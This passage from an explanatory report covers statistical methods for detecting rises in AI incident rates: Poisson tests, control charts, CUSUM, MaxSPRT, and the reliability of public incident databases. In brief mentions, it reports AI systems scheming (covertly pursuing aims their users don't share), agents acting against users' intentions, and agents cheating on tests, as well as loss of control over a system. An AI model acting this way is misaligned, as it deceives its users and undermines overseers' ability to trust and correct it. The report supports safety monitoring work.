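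If the developer's rate doubled from four incidents a year to eight, an exact test comparing the year before the change with the year after would detect it only about 13% of the time. A non-significant result would therefore be almost no evidence that the rate had not risen.

Passing the test also doesn't establish how much the rate rose. If the developer records 23 incidents and then 46, the 95% range for the true ratio runs from roughly 1.2 to 3.5, so the developer can be fairly sure that the rate rose, but not that it doubled. With 2 incidents and then 5, the range runs from 0.4 to 26.

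### When the earlier count is close to zero

Developers with very few incidents can calculate the probability directly instead of using the formula. Consider a period with no incidents followed by a period of equal exposure with k incidents. If the underlying rate has not changed, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period, so the chance that all k fall in the later one is (½)^k. This chance is 6.25% for four incidents and 3.1% for five, so a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, needs five incidents to reach significance at 5%.

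| Incidents in the earlier period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later incidents that make a significant rise (one-sided, 5%) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

After a year with four incidents, the next year would need twelve for the increase to be significant by this test. A jump from none to three isn't significant, though it often feels alarming. In an example from Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, a buyer of clover seed found no weed seeds in a sample taken before shipping and three in a sample taken on arrival. In a two-sided test, a difference that large has a 25% chance of arising by luck.

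The exact test is somewhat stricter than its nominal 5% false-alarm rate implies. Because counts are whole numbers, the developer usually can't set the rate at exactly 5% and has to accept a lower one. Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, found in simulations that the actual rate was frequently below 4%. A common correction, the mid-p version, counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. With this correction, four incidents after none would be enough, because the p-value would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%, which is below 5%.

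Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose an alternative test that doesn't take the total as given, and it reduces the chance figure for the clover seed from 25% to 9%. It does less to reduce the number of events needed, which is where the developer most needs help. With one-sided tests at 80% power, their sample sizes imply that either method needs about 60 events to detect a doubling, and that the alternative lowers the total for a 50% rise only from about 165 to 155. The better test is still worth using, but it won't greatly shorten the wait for enough incidents.

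### Unequal periods and longer baselines

Real periods rarely have equal exposure, and an incident is more likely to fall in the period with more runs even if the rate per run hasn't changed. If a developer's agents make one million runs in the first year and four million in the second, 80% of incidents would be expected in the second year at an unchanged rate. The test for an increase should be whether the second year's share is above 80%.

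One of Gu and colleagues' medical examples shows the adjustment. Women examined with X-ray fluoroscopy during treatment for tuberculosis had 41 cases of breast cancer in 28,010 person-years, while women without those examinations had 15 cases in 19,017. The first group had 60% of the person-years, so if the rates were equal, we would expect about 33 of the 56 cases in that group, and 41 or more would occur about one time in forty. The first group's rate was nearly twice as high, and it took 56 cases to distinguish that difference from chance.

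A developer can also compare periods of different lengths. If it already has ten years of records at four incidents a year, it would need about three and a half years at the doubled rate to have 80% power, compared with almost six when the two periods are equal. Even if it knew its baseline rate exactly, it would still need between two and a half and three years, because the later count has its own margin of error.

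Waiting longer can't fully make up for a short baseline. If the developer started keeping records only a year before its rate doubled, it would have about four baseline incidents, and no amount of later data would give it 80% power to detect the change. Even with a very precise later rate, it would be comparing that rate with a baseline that could be anywhere from one to ten incidents a year. To reach 80% power even with unlimited later data, it would need at least 13 baseline incidents, or more than three years of records. This is a good reason to start logging incidents before anyone suspects a trend. However, a long baseline is useful only if it still describes normal conditions, and it can easily go out of date when developers replace their models every few months.

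Engineers need similar numbers of events. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson describe a planned comparison of 20 planes with an existing component and 10 planes with a new one believed to fail half as often. To confirm this with 90% power in a one-sided exact test, the first fleet would have to fly 2,026 hours and the second 1,013, which means about 100 failures at the expected rates. An airline may fly those hours in weeks, but the AI developer gets only four incidents from its million runs a year and can't collect them any faster.

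If the developer's monitors are missing some incidents, though, it may be able to find more without waiting. Suppose the four recorded incidents a year are only half of the real total. A search that caught every incident would double the count and roughly halve the time needed to detect a change, provided the developer ran the same search over both periods.

### A gradual rise is harder to detect than a jump

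The figure of 69 assumes that the rate doubles suddenly and that the developer knows when. A new model release might cause a sudden jump, but the rate might instead rise gradually as agents take on longer tasks. If it doubles gradually over the whole recording period, the second half has on average only about 1.4 times as many incidents as the first, and the difference is much harder to detect.

Analysts usually handle gradual change with Poisson regression, which fits a smooth curve to the counts over time. Suppose the rate grows by a constant percentage each month and finishes the window at R times its starting level. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line that climbs by ln R from one end of the window to the other. If N incidents fall roughly evenly over the window, the uncertainty (standard error) in that climb is about √(12/N). The 12 appears because a point that lands at random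 on a line of length one has a variance of 1/12. To reach the chosen power, ln R must be at least z(α/2) + z(β) standard errors, so

N ≈ 12 × (z(α/2) + z(β))² / (ln R)²

With the usual error rates, detecting a gradual doubling takes 196 incidents, almost three times as many as detecting a sudden one. Detecting a gradual tripling takes 78, and a gradual 50% rise takes 573. If the developer's rate climbed smoothly from four incidents a year to eight, it would average about 5.8 a year, and collecting 196 incidents would take 34 years.

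When incidents are plentiful, regression can find a trend quickly. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected reports from public sources of AI systems misbehaving, including cases of scheming, in which a system covertly pursues aims its users don't share. Between the first and last 32 days of the 152-day study, distinct incidents rose from 2 a day to 10. Detecting a fivefold rise takes about 16 incidents, and those two periods alone had several hundred. A Poisson regression over the full study estimated growth of about 47% a month, a result that would be extremely unlikely by chance.

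With that many incidents, chance is no longer the main concern. To check whether people were simply posting more about AI, the study controlled for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI. The trend remained highly significant, but the estimated daily growth fell from 1.3% to 0.8%, or from 47% to about 27% a month. These controls don't measure how much people used the systems, so a rapid increase in the use of agents could still explain much of the rise. Collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't show whether it does.

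### Clustered incidents count for less

All of these totals assume that incidents are independent. If incidents come in clusters, the developer needs more of them. For example, if every underlying fault produces exactly two recorded incidents, a record of 70 incidents contains only 35 independent events, and the developer needs twice as many incidents for the same statistical power.

The variance-to-mean ratio measures this effect. Under the Poisson model it is 1. When every fault produces a pair, doubling each count doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the ratio is 2. In general, a ratio of φ makes each standard deviation in the sample-size formula √φ times as large. Since n depends on the square of those standard deviations, the correction is simple:

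incidents needed with clustering = φ × incidents needed without it

Abraham and colleagues' study of public incident records gives some idea of how large the variance-to-mean ratio might be. Their monthly counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents have a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, a ratio of 1.2. For deepfake incidents, the ratio is 1.85 after accounting for time trends, media attention and the availability of deepfake tools. Abraham and colleagues attribute this excess variance to the viral nature of deepfakes.

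| Variance-to-mean ratio | Incidents needed to detect a doubling | Years in each period, starting from four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 69 | 5.8 |
| 1.2 (autonomous vehicles) | 83 | 6.9 |
| 1.85 (deepfakes) | 128 | 10.7 |

Counting news reports instead of incidents can make clustering much worse. Abraham and colleagues also mention ratios of 12 to 14, apparently from an analysis that used the dates of reports instead of the dates of incidents. Their 75 vehicle incidents generated 565 reports, and reports about a single crash bunch together. With a ratio of 12, a developer would need more than 800 records to detect a doubling. Counting each attack once, on the date it happened, removes much of this clustering.

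The ratio is hard to estimate for a developer with few incidents. Even if the incidents were independent, the ratio calculated from six yearly counts would fall between about 0.2 and 2.6 in 95% of cases. A real trend also raises the ratio, since counts that climb from year to year vary more than counts around a steady average. A developer might reasonably use a ratio from a larger record, or run the calculation with ratios of 1 and 2 to see how much the answer changes.

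### Would looser standards help?

The 5% and 80% figures are only conventions, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer them. Scientists adopted them for situations in which a false claim might mislead other researchers for years, but a safety team might prefer to act on weaker evidence. The table shows how other choices change the number of incidents needed to detect a doubling. The false-alarm rates cover both rises and falls, so the chance of falsely declaring a rise is half the figure shown.

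| False-alarm rate | Power | Total incidents | Years in each period, starting from four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 129 | 10.8 |
| 5% | 90% | 91 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 80% | 69 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 80% | 54 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 39 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 50% | 15 | 1.3 |

A developer that cares only about rises can use the 10% row and have only a 5% chance of a false alarm, which saves more than a year in each period. Accepting a 20% false-alarm rate saves two and a half years. To get an answer within three years in total, the developer would also have to accept missing half of all true doublings. It would probably miss more than half, because the formula overstates the chance of detection at such small counts.

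The share of alarms that are wrong under looser standards depends on how often rates really change. Suppose 100 developers each run the comparison, and the rate has truly doubled at ten of them. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, about eight of the ten get a correct alarm, and about two of the other 90 get a false one. With a 20% false-alarm rate and the same power, eight still get a correct alarm but nine get a false one, so more than half of the alarms are wrong. If power also drops to 50%, five get a correct alarm and nine get a false one.

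Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm leads to a week of reading logs, nine wasted weeks may be worth it to learn about eight real problems years earlier. But developers would soon stop trusting the alarm if each one meant withdrawing a product. It seems sensible to use a loose threshold for starting an investigation and a strict one for announcing a trend.

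Even with a 20% false-alarm rate, the developer in the running example needs more than six years of records to have an 80% chance of noticing that its incidents have doubled. This assumes it tests the data only once, at the end, because checking every month and stopping at the first significant result would produce many more false alarms. To shorten the wait much further, it needs more incidents to count, for instance by combining its own with those of other developers.

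## Setting an alarm for incidents as they arrive

A developer that monitors its incidents tests the record every time a quarter ends or an incident comes in, rather than once after several years. Each test is another chance to mistake a random run of incidents for a change in the underlying rate.

The developer in the running example expects one incident a quarter. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever a quarter brings four or more. If the rate hasn't changed, the Poisson model gives the chance of a false alarm in any one quarter as

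1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 1.9%

If a developer averages one incident a quarter and sets its alarm to go off at four, each quarter has a 1.9% chance of a false alarm. Over five years (20 quarters), the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.981^20, or about 32%. If the rate doubles to two a quarter, each quarter has a 14.3% chance of reaching four, so the alarm takes seven quarters on average to go off. By then the developer will have had about 14 incidents at the new rate.

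| Alarm when a quarter has at least | False-alarm chance per quarter | Chance of a false alarm in five years | Average wait after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 8.0% | 81% | 3.1 quarters |
| 4 incidents | 1.9% | 32% | 7.0 quarters |
| 5 incidents | 0.4% | 7% | 19 quarters |

*Statistical Process Control Charts for Public Health Monitoring* (Schuh and Canham-Chervak, 2014) describes the usual convention, which is to raise an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above its average. The US Army applies this rule to soldiers' injuries. Under the same rule, the developer would raise an alarm at five or more incidents and would take nearly five years to notice a doubling.

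Any threshold will eventually give a false alarm if testing goes on forever, as Woodall (2006) points out in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*. He therefore recommends judging an alarm by the average time between false alarms and the average time it takes to detect a real change. The rule of four gives a false alarm about once in 53 quarters, or 13 years.

Monitoring several things at once also multiplies false alarms. If a developer tracked ten types of incident, expected one of each type per quarter, and set a separate alarm for each at four per quarter, it would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which applies repeated tests to people's reports of harm from AI systems, says its kind of work would benefit directly from methods that control for both testing repeatedly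 over time and testing several things at once. Woodall sees no remedy except raising the thresholds.

### Watching the gaps between incidents

A count has to wait for its period to fill up, and a calendar boundary can split a cluster in two. A time-between-events chart avoids both problems by recording how long each incident took to follow the last one. If incidents arrive at a steady rate λ, the chance that a gap is shorter than t is

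P(gap < t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

With four incidents a year, one gap in fifty will be shorter than 1.8 days. An alarm triggered by every such gap would go off falsely about once every 12.5 years, roughly as often as the rule of four. But because one short gap is weak evidence, the alarm would take about 25 incidents, or more than three years, to detect a doubling of the incident rate.

Requiring several short gaps in a row works better. The "sets method", which Woodall traces to a 1978 proposal for monitoring birth defects, signals when a fixed number of successive gaps are all below a limit. For the developer, a rule that signals after four successive gaps shorter than 51 days would give a false alarm about every 50 incidents and would catch a doubling of the incident rate after about 12 incidents. The rule is easy to explain and needs no software, but a single gap of 52 days restarts the count,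 however short the earlier gaps were.

The developer can measure the gaps between incidents in agent runs instead of days, so that growth in use won't set off the alarm by itself.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) keeps a running score of how far the number of incidents exceeds the baseline prediction. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) recommends a version of the CUSUM over the sets method for rare health events.

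For Poisson counts, the developer updates the score S at the end of each period, using that period's count Y:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + Y − k)

The method raises an alarm when S reaches a level h. The allowance k lies between the normal count and the higher count the developer wants to detect. A standard choice is k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀), where μ₀ is the normal average per period and μ₁ is the raised one. For a rise from one incident a quarter to two, k is 1.44, which the developer could round to 1.5. Setting h at 3 then gives a false alarm about every 53 quarters, the same rate as the rule of four.

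Suppose four successive quarters bring 0, 3, 2 and 3 incidents. The rule of four never fires, but the CUSUM goes 0, 1.5, 2.0, 3.5 and sets off the alarm at the end of the year. The CUSUM is not allowed to fall below zero, because a few quiet years would otherwise make it negative and delay the alarm when incidents later rose.

The same idea works on gaps. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, gives the rule for X, the time since the last incident:

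C(new) = max(0, C(old) + k − X)

Each incident adds k to the score, and each day without one takes a day off. Bourke tabulates the best k and h for nine sizes of change. To catch a doubling with one false alarm per 50 incidents, k is 0.79 of the normal gap and h is 3.10 normal gaps. For the developer, whose normal gap is a quarter, that is 72 days and 283 days. Here is the same year, with the ninth incident arriving early in the next:

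| Incident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days since the last one | 110 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 12 | 23 |
| Score | 0 | 32 | 74 | 86 | 138 | 175 | 192 | 252 | 301 |

The alarm sounds at the ninth incident, on day 385. The sets method would have missed this rise because the gaps of 60 and 55 days interrupted its runs of short gaps. The quarterly CUSUM is twenty days faster in this record, but the version based on gaps is faster on average.

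| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more incidents in a quarter | 53 quarters | 7.0 quarters |
| Four gaps in a row under 51 days | 50 quarters | 6.1 quarters |
| CUSUM of quarterly counts | 53 quarters | 5.3 quarters |
| CUSUM of gaps | 50 quarters | 5.0 quarters |

The figures for the two quarterly rules assume that the rate doubles on the first day of a quarter. If it doubled partway through, the rules would be a little slower to detect the change. Grouping incidents by quarter does more harm when the rise is sharp. By Bourke's figures, a chart tuned to a tenfold rise would catch it after 3.5 incidents, or about a month at that rate, while a developer that compiled its counts only at the end of each quarter might not look at them until two months later. Schuh, Woodall and Camelio compared CUSUMs of gaps with CUSUMs of grouped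 counts and found that the loss from grouping can be significant.

Reducing false alarms delays detection only slightly. In Bourke's tables, going from one false alarm per 50 incidents to one per 100 raises the delay in detecting a doubling of the incident rate from 9.9 incidents to 12.6, and going to one per 200 raises it to 15.5. Clustering is a bigger problem because it makes false alarms more frequent. When Bourke made the gaps between incidents more irregular than the Poisson model allows, a chart designed for one false alarm per 100 incidents gave one per 44. That irregularity corresponds to a long-run variance-to-mean ratio of about 1.6, which is between the ratios for the public records of autonomous-vehicle and deepfake incidents.

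Five quarters is a much shorter wait than the years needed for the two-period comparison. Part of the gain comes from tolerating more false alarms, since a chart that gives a false alarm every 50 quarters on average has about a one-in-three chance of giving one within five years. The rest comes from assuming that the developer knows its baseline exactly.

### Testing a new product from its first day

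Vaccine monitors have a slightly different problem. They know when the possible cause of harm appeared, and they want to find out as soon as possible whether the rate of adverse events after the new vaccine exceeds the background rate. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which began near-real-time monitoring in 2004, checks its data every week using the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* has since applied the same test to monthly data.

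The test compares how well two explanations fit the record so far. One is the baseline, under which the expected number of events to date is μ. The other is whichever higher rate fits the c observed events best. The logarithm of the ratio between the two fits is

score = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

and the score is zero whenever c is no greater than μ. Before starting, the developer chooses how long to watch, as a number of expected incidents T, and looks up the score that gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole watch, however often it looks. After that it updates the score at every look and stops at the first one that reaches the level.

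Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated these levels exactly. They found a flaw in the original test, which can signal after a single event if it comes early enough. At T = 20, which is five years for the developer, one incident within the first 22 hours would trigger the alarm. They suggest requiring at least four events before signaling, which also lets the developer use a lower alarm level from then on, 3.18 instead of 3.63.

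| End of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents expected so far | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Incidents that raise an alarm | 11 | 17 | 22 | 28 | 33 |

If the developer had looked only once, at the end of the fifth year, 29 incidents would have been enough, four fewer than continuous monitoring requires.

In return, problems are found early. With a minimum of three events, Kulldorff and Silva's test has a 94% chance of detecting a rate that is double the baseline from the first day, and when it does, the alarm comes after 6.6 quarters on average. The rule of four is no faster and is six times as likely to give a false alarm.

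The test is much worse at catching a change that comes later. Suppose the developer has three normal years with 12 incidents, and then the rate doubles. By the end of the fifth year, the expected total is 28 incidents, compared with 20 at the baseline rate. That gives a score of only 1.4, because the normal years dilute the bad ones. A CUSUM, whose score cannot fall below zero, suits a change that might come at any time. The MaxSPRT suits a new model release, when the developer knows exactly when to start counting.

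Releases don't last long, though, and if a model stays in use for six months, the developer expects only two incidents. For a monitoring period of that length, with a minimum of three events, Kulldorff and Silva's figures give a 32% chance of detecting a doubled rate and a 65% chance of detecting a tripled one. Even a fourfold rise would go undetected about one time in seven.

### Thresholds borrowed from banking

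Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring to catch abnormal rises in ongoing harms. First, developers agree on categories of harm, because nobody can compare or add up measures that only partly overlap, such as OpenAI's count of users with mental-health risk factors and Anthropic's measure of how often conversations have "disempowerment potential". Second, developers replace one-off research disclosures with continuous monitoring. Third, thresholds are set to flag a spike above the baseline, an increase sustained over a defined period, or a particular category crossing a fixed level.

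The practice of standardizing reports before monitoring them against a tolerance comes from finance. Under the Basel II rules, banks had to agree on categories of loss and report them consistently before they could monitor their operational losses against tolerances. Banks also compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance when disruption to an important service would become intolerable.

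A fraud baseline is the normal level of fraud, so exceeding it suggests that something has changed. An impact tolerance is a limit on what is acceptable, and a firm can breach it even when nothing has changed. For example, a developer with a steady ten serious incidents a year would set off a baseline alarm only by chance, but it would exceed a ceiling of eight a year.

The proposal gives no numbers for any of its thresholds, including how large a spike must be, how long a rise must last, and how many false alarms a regulator should accept. The most specific figures that Gomez and colleagues cite come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms' computer systems. They include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. These figures measure the size of a single incident, so they can't show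 whether incidents are becoming more frequent.

For rare incidents, the charts can supply the missing thresholds. A spike could be defined as four incidents in a quarter, and a sustained rise as a CUSUM of 3. Each threshold would give a false alarm about once every 13 years. For harms as common as the risk factors OpenAI counts, a 1% rise would be seven standard deviations, so almost any real change would be statistically significant. The threshold for these harms has to come from a judgement about how much extra harm is too much.

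### When the baseline is wrong or out of date

Every alarm described so far compares new incidents with a baseline rate that is assumed to be exact. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that the MaxSPRT for Poisson counts assumes the reference rate is known without error. After 23 incidents, the developer knows only that its annual rate is probably between 2.5 and 6.0. If the true rate is 6.0, the rule of four gives a false alarm every 15 quarters instead of every 53. If it is 2.5, a doubling takes 26 quarters to set off the alarm. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) found the same problem in charts of the time between events. The target was about 370 events between false alarms, but the results for a baseline of 30 events ranged from about 105 to 513. The range narrowed to between about 350 and 390 only with a baseline of 8,000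 events.

Schuh and Canham-Chervak advise using at least 20 to 25 past data points for a baseline, and suggest monthly data as a quick way to get them. This works for frequent injuries, but the 24 monthly counts the developer could collect in two years would contain only eight incidents in total.

An accurate baseline can also become outdated. If the developer's runs double to two million a year and the rate per run stays the same, it will average two incidents a quarter, and the rule of four will go off about once every seven quarters even though the agents are no worse. Better detection has the same effect. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Datalink's founders tested their method on two whooping-cough vaccines whose risks they thought they knew. The older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, the reverse of what earlier trials had suggested.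 The raw data showed strong trends in recorded seizures over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

One remedy is to reset the baseline by discarding the old data and starting again. Schuh and Canham-Chervak recommend this after a lasting improvement, since limits based on the worse years would be too lenient. It is also necessary when a new model behaves so differently that its predecessor's record is a poor guide to it. But a reset leaves the developer with no baseline incidents. It needs at least 13 for a reasonable chance of ever confirming a doubling, so each reset means waiting more than three years. A developer that reset with every release would never have a baseline.

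It takes less work to keep the old rate and recalculate the expected count each period, allowing for current exposure and any change in detection probability. With two million runs a year, the expected count is two a quarter, and the developer should raise the alarm threshold from four incidents to six, which gives a 1.7% chance of a false alarm. *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025) develops a chart of this kind for pipeline accidents, in which the analyst recalculates the limits at each failure.

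Adjusting for exposure loses almost no precision if the developer logs its runs. Adjusting for detection loses more, because the developer has to estimate how much its monitors have improved, and that estimate has its own error. Suppose the developer has 23 baseline incidents and knows the improvement to within about 20%, which is the relative error of a count of 25 incidents. Combined with the error in the baseline count, this makes the adjusted baseline only as precise as one built on 12 incidents, so the adjustment loses the equivalent of 11 incidents. That is still better than losing all 23, but it is a strong reason to run new monitors over old transcripts before switching.

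### Recent months always look safer

The latest part of any incident record is incomplete because incidents surface late. Anthropic's January incident, for example, surfaced in August. Abraham and colleagues found that autonomous-vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database, while deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day.

Suppose the developer's incidents also take 170 days on average to surface, with each undiscovered incident equally likely to surface on any given day. At the end of a year in which exactly one incident was expected each quarter, it would know about this share of them:

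| Quarter | First | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents known by the end of the year | 85% | 74% | 55% | 23% |

A steady rate would look like a steep fall. Waiting until nearly all the incidents have been reported would fix this, but an alarm that runs a year behind isn't much use.

Abraham and colleagues correct for the delay by "nowcasting", or estimating from past delays how many incidents have happened but not yet surfaced. For an alarm, lowering the expected count is simpler. If the developer should know about only 0.23 incidents from the latest quarter, two known incidents are already unusual, with a 2.2% chance of occurring if the rate hasn't changed. This correction limits false alarms, but it can't recover the missing incidents. If the rate had doubled, an alarm set at two known incidents would detect it in that quarter 7.6% of the time, about half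 as often as if every incident were known immediately. Over the whole year, about 1.6 of the four expected incidents are still unknown to the developer.

The delays also change. A thorough search of old logs uncovers a batch of past incidents at once and makes the old delay figures obsolete. The developer should then recalculate the score using the dates the events occurred. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* reports that in a sequential test, adding missed events at the next look doesn't increase false alarms. An event that is counted and later turns out not to qualify is harder to handle, because it may already have set off an alarm.

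### When one event is enough

Gomez and colleagues propose immediate escalation, without waiting for a pattern or confirmed harm, if an AI system has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a model's weights (the numbers that would let a thief run it) have left the developer's control, or if the developer has lost control of the system.

They give three conditions that together justify such a trigger: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single organisation can see both the dangerous event and the harm that follows. The theft of model weights meets all three. For example, the developer may see the theft but not what the thief does next. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, nevertheless counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury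 or property damage.

A trigger of this kind can go off whether or not there is a trend. Suppose a developer has no weights stolen for five years and then has some stolen in the sixth. If the underlying rate and exposure were constant, a single theft in those six years had a one in six chance of falling in the latest one. The range for the annual rate, based on the sixth year alone, runs from about one theft in 40 years to more than five a year. The theft is therefore almost no statistical evidence about whether things are getting worse.

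The developer should act after one theft because a chart that needs four incidents would not signal until three more had happened. For an ordinary incident, where an agent enters a system and does little damage, the developer can wait for a pattern, and escalating every case would mean an emergency each quarter. The list of triggers therefore has to be short, and the developer has to choose them by how bad each kind of event could be. An event on the list should still go into the ordinary count, but whatever the developer changes in response may also change the incident rate and make the baseline out of date.

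## What public records of AI incidents can show

A developer with only four incidents a year might look for a baseline in the public records, which hold thousands of entries. Others already draw trends from these records. In a 2026 blog post, the AI Incident Database called fraud using deepfakes (fake images, video or voices made with AI) "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud happening on an industrial scale.

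### How entries get into the records

Volunteers send mostly news articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors combine articles about the same event into one incident. The database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025 and 1,460 by spring 2026, when Mengesha and colleagues described it. By then, 123 named people had sent in 84% of submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read and don't search systematically, so the count depends partly on what a small group of people reads and how much free time they have.

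The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects its entries automatically from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service called Event Registry groups articles covering the same occurrence into an event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in the monitor, 9,218 of them incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December 2026 it listed about 19,565.

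In the spring the OECD's monitor was ten times as large as the AI Incident Database, partly because it includes more entries that aren't separate events. It adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after a death could therefore become a second entry. Many of the hazards it lists aren't events. Of 17 consecutive entries from the first two days of December 2026, nine were hazards. Seven of those nine were warnings, including one from Elon Musk that AI could drive humanity extinct, and only one was a near miss, a thwarted cyberattack on Greek ministries.

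METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had 44 entries in June 2026. In each, an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose the 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, so a less selective catalogue could have been about three times as long. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on three of its models, which probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its agents behave.

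### Thousands of entries, a handful of comparable events

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether chatbots were encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide and self-harm more often in 2025 than in 2024. Their search of the OECD monitor for American cases returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or articles about chatbots and suicide in general. Removing these left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025.

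An almost tenfold rise in matches had shrunk to a rise from one case to three, or from two to six. If nothing had changed, four cases would split three to one or more unevenly about 63% of the time, and eight would split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

Counting the people harmed doesn't help detect a trend, because a few entries can dominate the total. By that measure, the AI Incident Database's total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and nearly all of the increase came from two entries. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters.

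Mengesha and colleagues used company data to estimate the rate of bad chatbot responses, which could not be done from the public records. They combined OpenAI's figures with estimates of chatbot use, and concluded that American conversations about suicide or self-harm had tripled from about 4 million to 12 million. By their estimate, bad responses had risen only from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share had fallen from 60% to 33%. The estimates of bad responses are probably too high, because OpenAI measured its models on deliberately challenging conversations. The fall in the share also comes entirely from improvements to ChatGPT after July 2025, which the calculation assumes other companies matched.

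Other categories are just as mixed. The 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database include a wildfire incident involving the navigation app Waze and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The database rates only three of the 75 above "minor", and these are two of them. The record also includes two well-known deaths, but neither has the top severity rating, apparently because the scale measures effects on national security. Someone looking only for serious crashes would have to read the individual cases.

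Before an incident appears in a news-based database, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, write it down and report it. The report then has to be found and accepted as within the database's scope. If four in five incidents get through each of these six steps, only about a quarter are recorded. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a shocking chatbot reply in the United States has a good chance of being recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has very little chance. A break-in by an AI agent during a company's internal test will usually be recorded only if the company announces it.

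### A test against California's collision reports

Autonomous vehicles are one of the few cases where a public record of AI incidents can be checked against a better one. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its miles driven every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count 85 shared months, although those dates span only 74.) The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

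The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 means they were unrelated. Because news takes time to appear, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

They then sorted every month into one of six phases that they had adapted from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", using each record separately. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

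kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

Part of this poor result comes from the small number of incidents. The database had none in 46 of the 85 months. This put those months in a phase that never occurred in the state's record, so the two records could not have agreed. In the other 39 months, they agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Sparse data also limits the correlation. The state received about nine collision reports a month, more than ten times the number of incidents in the database. If the database had included one in thirteen of those collisions at random, and the monthly number of collisions typically varied by about five, the correlation would be only about 0.4.

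But 0.123 is well below 0.4, so sparseness can't be the whole explanation. The AI Incident Database also includes incidents outside California, and journalists don't choose crashes at random. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the database's count rose slightly, so a regulator relying on it would not have seen that most of the danger from Cruise's cars had gone.

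The phases depend heavily on single incidents. Moving one threshold to half a standard deviation above the average changes 26 months from "unmitigated" to "mitigated". In a record this sparse, a month with one incident is slightly less than half a standard deviation above the average, so the threshold determines whether one incident counts as a high level.

This comparison can't show whether the AI Incident Database is a reasonable guide to serious collisions. Companies must report even minor bumps to the state, whereas the press tends to cover dramatic crashes, so the database might still be a reasonable guide to serious collisions even if it misses many minor ones.

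### Did autonomous vehicles become safer per mile?

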